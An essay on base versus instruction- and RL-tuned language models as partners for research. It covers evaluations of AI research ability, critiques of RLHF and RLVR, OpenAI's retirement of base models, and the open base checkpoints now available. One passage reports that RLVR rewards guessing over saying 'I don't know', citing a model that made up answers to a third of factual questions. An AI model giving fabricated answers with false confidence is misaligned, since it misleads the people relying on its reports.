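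In November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes Alpöge on how they divided the work: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

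These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the "Cyborgism" claim, that tuning leaves a model able to give only stock answers. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, a tuned model helped to find one or the other. But Williams points out that the proof was so long and rough that mathematicians couldn't yet say what new ideas it contained.

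Nobody ran the base versions of these models on the same problems, so we can't tell from the proofs whether tuning helped the models find the ideas, made finding them harder, or only affected how they carried them out.

Getting each step right matters a great deal in long arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof has 1,000 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the proof in about 37% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Real models can do better than this because they can go back and correct mistakes, but reinforcement learning strengthens that habit. A proof-checker can pick out the correct proofs, which should favour the more varied model, but variety alone won't produce a correct proof of a thousand steps.

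Models have a weaker record on tasks where no program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard the group sets for its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

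In another Epoch test, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing.

One would expect a model with a narrow range to reuse old ideas and stop at the first attempt, but one would expect the same of a model that simply has poor research habits, some of which a human colleague can correct by asking for a tenth attempt. Epoch's results can't separate these explanations, because it didn't test base models. A fair test would be hard because, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the work tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, which a base model does badly without further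 training.

The reports closest to janus's field come from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what it would mean for one to be aligned. In March 2026 someone asked on LessWrong, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether AI was helping yet. One researcher replied that a colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. The researcher said the models were best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts and sometimes combining a few of them into a proof. For anything novel, the researcher said, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

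When asked later whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, had changed this, the researcher said that both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that their value for novel theory was still unclear. The researcher also said that Claude Code, by contrast, had dramatically sped up coding. An older post, *LLMs for Alignment Research*, describes the same difference. Pointing out one error after another produced working code, but discussing technical safety work produced "garbage".

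These complaints fit the idea that tuned models are poor partners for early-stage thinking. But janus had also found that GPT-3, a base model, was of little direct help with alignment research. Nobody in the LessWrong thread compared the two kinds of model, and perhaps neither could do this work.

### What people now propose

The objection that the human becomes the bottleneck has grown stronger since 2023. In the discussion of Amdahl's law under "Cyborgism", a defender of the approach conceded that AI agents would eventually outcompete work steered by people, but wanted tools to keep humans involved for as long as possible. Alpöge was still involved in the Riemann proof, but nobody could have written 17 million lines of Lean by choosing among continuations at every paragraph. The objection is weaker when someone is still deciding what to work on, because there is no long job to hand over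 yet.

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* makes a different case for staying close to the base model. Its author regards base models as the best statistical models anyone has built, and regrets that developers use them mainly as starting points for chatbots. If you ask ChatGPT for plausible news from 2030, you can't tell whether the answer is an extrapolation from real news, a science-fiction trope, or something written to please. The essay proposes training on text with explicit labels for date, author and type of document, so that a user could ask for a news article dated 2030 and know better what the model based it on.

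The proposed model would also have to pass consistency checks. For example, if it summarises a text, the summary should make the original text more probable when the model expands it again. The author's brother asked Claude to learn his email style from samples. Claude summarised the style as clear, concise and professional, then wrote emails that sounded like Spock.

The essay also suggests that RLHF's penalty may run in the wrong direction for preserving variety. As usually written, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the new model gives answers that the earlier model would rarely have given, but small when it stops giving some of the earlier model's answers. If the earlier model's answers were all equally likely, and the new model drops half of them and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, the penalty is only one bit. If the two models were swapped in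 the formula, it would be infinite.

The essay proposes a kind of model that doesn't exist yet, and it reports no experiments. Its argument isn't a recommendation to use today's base models. The author calls prompting them "opaque and challenging" because a base model's output depends on every detail of a prompt's format, including what the prompt leaves out.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that the best model for open-ended thinking may be a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) from before heavy RLVR. This would be a compromise within the training that companies already do. Apart from narrowing, the essay's main concern is false confidence. RLVR typically gives no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. The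 essay cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1.

In philosophy, the right response is often that the question is confused, and a model trained to always answer may stop noticing when it is. One of the essay's sample tests is the question of why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he didn't do.

The essay also presents the opposing case. Research requires holding a long argument together, checking steps and synthesising literatures, and the author thinks these abilities come from the same training the essay questions. One suggestion is to divide the work, with a more varied model generating ideas and a more rigorous one looking for flaws in them. The two kinds of model are already hard to separate, because even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned to imitate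 the written reasoning of earlier RLVR models.

As far as the author knew, nobody had compared checkpoints on philosophical or conceptual work. The essay proposes starting with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in families that include base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. The models could answer forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, and trained philosophers could grade the reasoning, rather than the conclusion, in each model's best attempt out of many. Outsiders would need AI companies' help to test the most capable models. The author asks these companies to keep checkpoints from before and after each major kind of training and, if an earlier one proves better at this work, to develop it and give safety researchers access.

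## Which base models can researchers still use?

Researchers can now download base models far larger than any that janus used, but OpenAI, which hosted nearly all the models behind "Cyborgism", no longer offers any. Customers used those models through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets a program send text to a model and get text back. Nobody outside the company could keep a copy, so when OpenAI shut down a model, the work that depended on it stopped.

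### Three days' notice

On 20 March 2023, less than six weeks after "Cyborgism" appeared, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of models for writing code, on 23 March. Codex included code-davinci-002, the base model janus relied on. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat model that then ran ChatGPT.

The loudest complaints were about reproducibility. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount. If someone fails to reproduce one of those results on a newer model, they can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's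 chief executive, was more conciliatory, writing "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model" and promising to keep it running for researchers.

Researchers had to apply through a form. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI hadn't explained who counted as a researcher or how many people it would approve, and that it offered access only "for a limited period of time".

OpenAI kept code-davinci-002 running after its announced shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June, more than two months after the shutdown date. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, gives the model two closing dates, 23 March 2023 among the Codex models and 4 January 2024 among the "Base GPT models". Most likely, public access ended on the first date and researchers' access on the second. The second entry recommends gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement.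 OpenAI trained that model much as it had trained text-davinci-003, so researchers who had chosen code-davinci-002 to avoid tuning were offered a tuned model.

### The last base models in OpenAI's API

OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 base models, including davinci, on the same day in January 2024. It had announced this six months earlier, explaining that its chat interface already accounted for 97% of GPT use in the API and that it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. It also said it had no plans to release new models through the older Completions interface, in which a program sends any text and the model continues it. People use base models this way, so the announcement suggested that OpenAI was unlikely to release a new one.

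OpenAI provided two replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002. The price of the larger model fell from $20 to $2 per million tokens, and Microsoft's *davinci-002* page describes it as smaller and faster than its predecessors. It was a modest model even for its time. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page lists its intelligence as "Low" and recommends that most customers use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would close both models on 28 September 2026, citing declining usage. This time it recommended gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, which are small tuned models. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a community-maintained tracker, lists both base models as closed on that date, and by mid-November OpenAI had removed them from its list of models awaiting shutdown. In August 2026 they were the only two base models in OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, and the tracker shows no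 new one since, so OpenAI's API now appears to have no base model.

### Access by arrangement

OpenAI's research programmes don't fill this gap. Its Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend only on publicly available models. The full $1,000 would once have bought 500 million tokens from davinci-002. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites safety researchers to try the company's next frontier models early. But OpenAI has never put the base version of GPT-4, or of any later model, on general sale, so outsiders need a private arrangement to use one.

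A larger programme, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, will give 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models for a year. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) notes that the programme serves mathematicians and scientists in general, whereas people who study AI itself have been asking for models' weights (their parameters) and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping weights private helps prevent misuse. Researchers reply that limited access hampers reproducibility, safety work and independent evaluation.

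The risk of misuse is a stronger argument against releasing a base model's weights than against offering the model through an API and keeping the weights private. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that this kind of gated release makes misuse much easier to prevent. But base models aren't trained to refuse harmful requests, so the company has to rely on filters and monitoring. That could justify withholding the base version of a frontier model, though it is a poor explanation for why OpenAI closed davinci-002, a weak model it had sold for three years, and OpenAI didn't give misuse as the reason.

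Cost and low demand explain that closure better. A server has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory even when it gets few requests, so a model with few users costs more per request. Some of those users are passionate about base models. Nous Research's *The Instruct Monomyth*, for example, describes instruction tuning as "active exile from infinity", but offers no evidence that base models do anything better.

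For someone who uses a base model to think, losing access matters mainly because what they learned about that model may not apply to the next one, and less because results can't be reproduced. janus, for example, spent months learning what one family of models continued well. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because no company can take them back.

### What anyone can download

Several developers published base checkpoints in 2026, some of them very large. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers base versions of both its V4 models. The larger, V4-Pro-Base, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3. Arcee AI, an American company, has published base checkpoints of its Trinity models, the largest of which has 398 billion parameters.

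Ant Group, another Chinese company, released two base models in August, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) (the title begins, roughly, "Developers wanted base models, and Ant really delivered"). Ant published three checkpoints of each model: one from pretraining, one from mid-training (a late part of pretraining that adds selected data), and a final one made by merging several checkpoints.

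The most open releases are smaller models. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2, which also made Olmo 3, announced five models on 30 November, along with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. In December OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released a nine-billion-parameter model, described in *Prelude 9B*, also with its data and intermediate checkpoints.

The main obstacle to running these models is memory. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit precision. Most of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, but all the parameters still have to be available. The table gives the approximate memory needed for the weights alone. It assumes 8-bit precision for DeepSeek's models, which is mostly how the company publishes them, and 16-bit for the rest.

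| Base model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro (largest) | 2.7 billion | all | 5 GB |
| Ling-3.0-tiny-base (Ant) | 7.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 16 GB |
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | all | 18 GB |
| Trinity Mini (Arcee) | 26 billion | 3 billion | 52 GB |
| Ling-3.0-flash-base (Ant) | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 248 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 284 billion | 13 billion | 284 GB |
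| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 398 billion | 13 billion | 796 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,600 GB |

A gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold any of the first three. An H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base needs at least four and V4-Pro-Base at least twenty, and both need extra memory for the text they are processing. Researchers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely, at some risk of changing its outputs, and they can rent the chips by the hour. Even so, researchers who needed only an OpenAI account and a copy of Loom in 2023 now have to set up a server or find a company that will host the model.

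### What counts as a base model now

NicholasKees and janus wrote about models that had learned mostly from text people had put online. Recent base models learn from a different mixture. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee, said in his 2026 talk *The Base Model is Dead* that web text made up roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mixture but only 15% of the mixture for MAI-Thinking-1, a recent reasoning model. The two mixtures may define web text differently, so the comparison is rough. Code, science and mathematics have replaced much of the web text.

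Developers have also moved material from post-training into earlier stages. Singh points to Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining mixture includes questions with answers and conversations of the kind that developers normally save for supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training goes further by including long records of AI agents at work. The purpose is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which now does much more than adjust a model's manner. InstructGPT's tuning took little compute compared with its pretraining, but a Xiaomi lab head cited by Singh reported using about as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. A researcher who picks the base version of a recent model may therefore give up more ability than someone who picked GPT-3 over InstructGPT.

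A small amount of instruction data can change a base model's behaviour a great deal. Suppose instruction examples make up a share $s$ of the training documents. A request such as "explain the moon landing to a six-year-old" opens a fraction $a$ of those examples and a fraction $b$ of ordinary documents. If the model has learned these frequencies, then on seeing such a request it should expect to be in an instruction example with probability

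$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

With invented values of 1% for $s$, 100% for $a$ and 0.1% for $b$, the result is about 91%. GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing request with more requests, but this model would usually answer it. The effect should be much weaker for prompts that look like stories or forum threads, since instruction data contains fewer of those. janus mostly used such prompts, so mid-training may weaken their method less than this example suggests.

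Chatbot text on the web should have a similar effect. People have posted a great deal of it since late 2022, and a model trained on a recent copy of the web learns to continue it. Developers take this problem seriously. According to Singh, the makers of MAI-Thinking-1 filtered other models' outputs out of their web data. Davinci-002 was weak, but one advantage was that its training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

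Singh thinks the names of the training stages are no longer very informative, and would rather distinguish learning to predict supplied text from reinforcement learning. That distinction makes sense for planning a training run, but it groups supervised fine-tuning with pretraining, even though supervised fine-tuning was the stage that narrowed the Olmo 3 models most. For the kind of work "Cyborgism" describes, the text a model has learned to imitate matters more than whether reinforcement learning has started.

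### A "true" base model

Arcee AI has released a checkpoint for people who want the older kind of base model, trained without instruction data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* presents three versions of the company's largest model. Preview is lightly tuned for chat. Base is the finished model, pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a copy saved at 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee had added any instruction data or begun annealing, which means lowering the learning rate, usually while training on selected, high-quality data. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. According to VentureBeat, developers typically introduce instruction data in these later phases. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* recommends the checkpoint for research, probing and further training.

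TrueBase is probably the closest large model to what NicholasKees and janus had in mind, but it may have learned from some synthetic text. Singh reports that Arcee used such text at web scale to train Trinity Large, mostly by having a model rephrase existing documents, and some of it may have been in the first 10 trillion tokens, which TrueBase was trained on. Rephrasing keeps a document's information but changes its wording to a model's, so a checkpoint can have seen no instruction data and still have learned from a lot of machine-written prose. The smaller Trinity Mini has a different limitation. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, it had already trained on significant amounts of mathematics and code before annealing began.

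Other releases also include checkpoints from earlier in training. Ant's pretraining checkpoints come from before mid-training, and OpenEuroLLM published Prelude checkpoints from before and after annealing. If a finished base model seems too much like an assistant, a researcher can try the earlier checkpoint, although it will usually be less capable.

Older models have greater drawbacks. Pythia, a family of open base models from 2023, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT existed. But according to Ai2, its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. That is about three pages of text, which leaves little room for a research problem and its notes.
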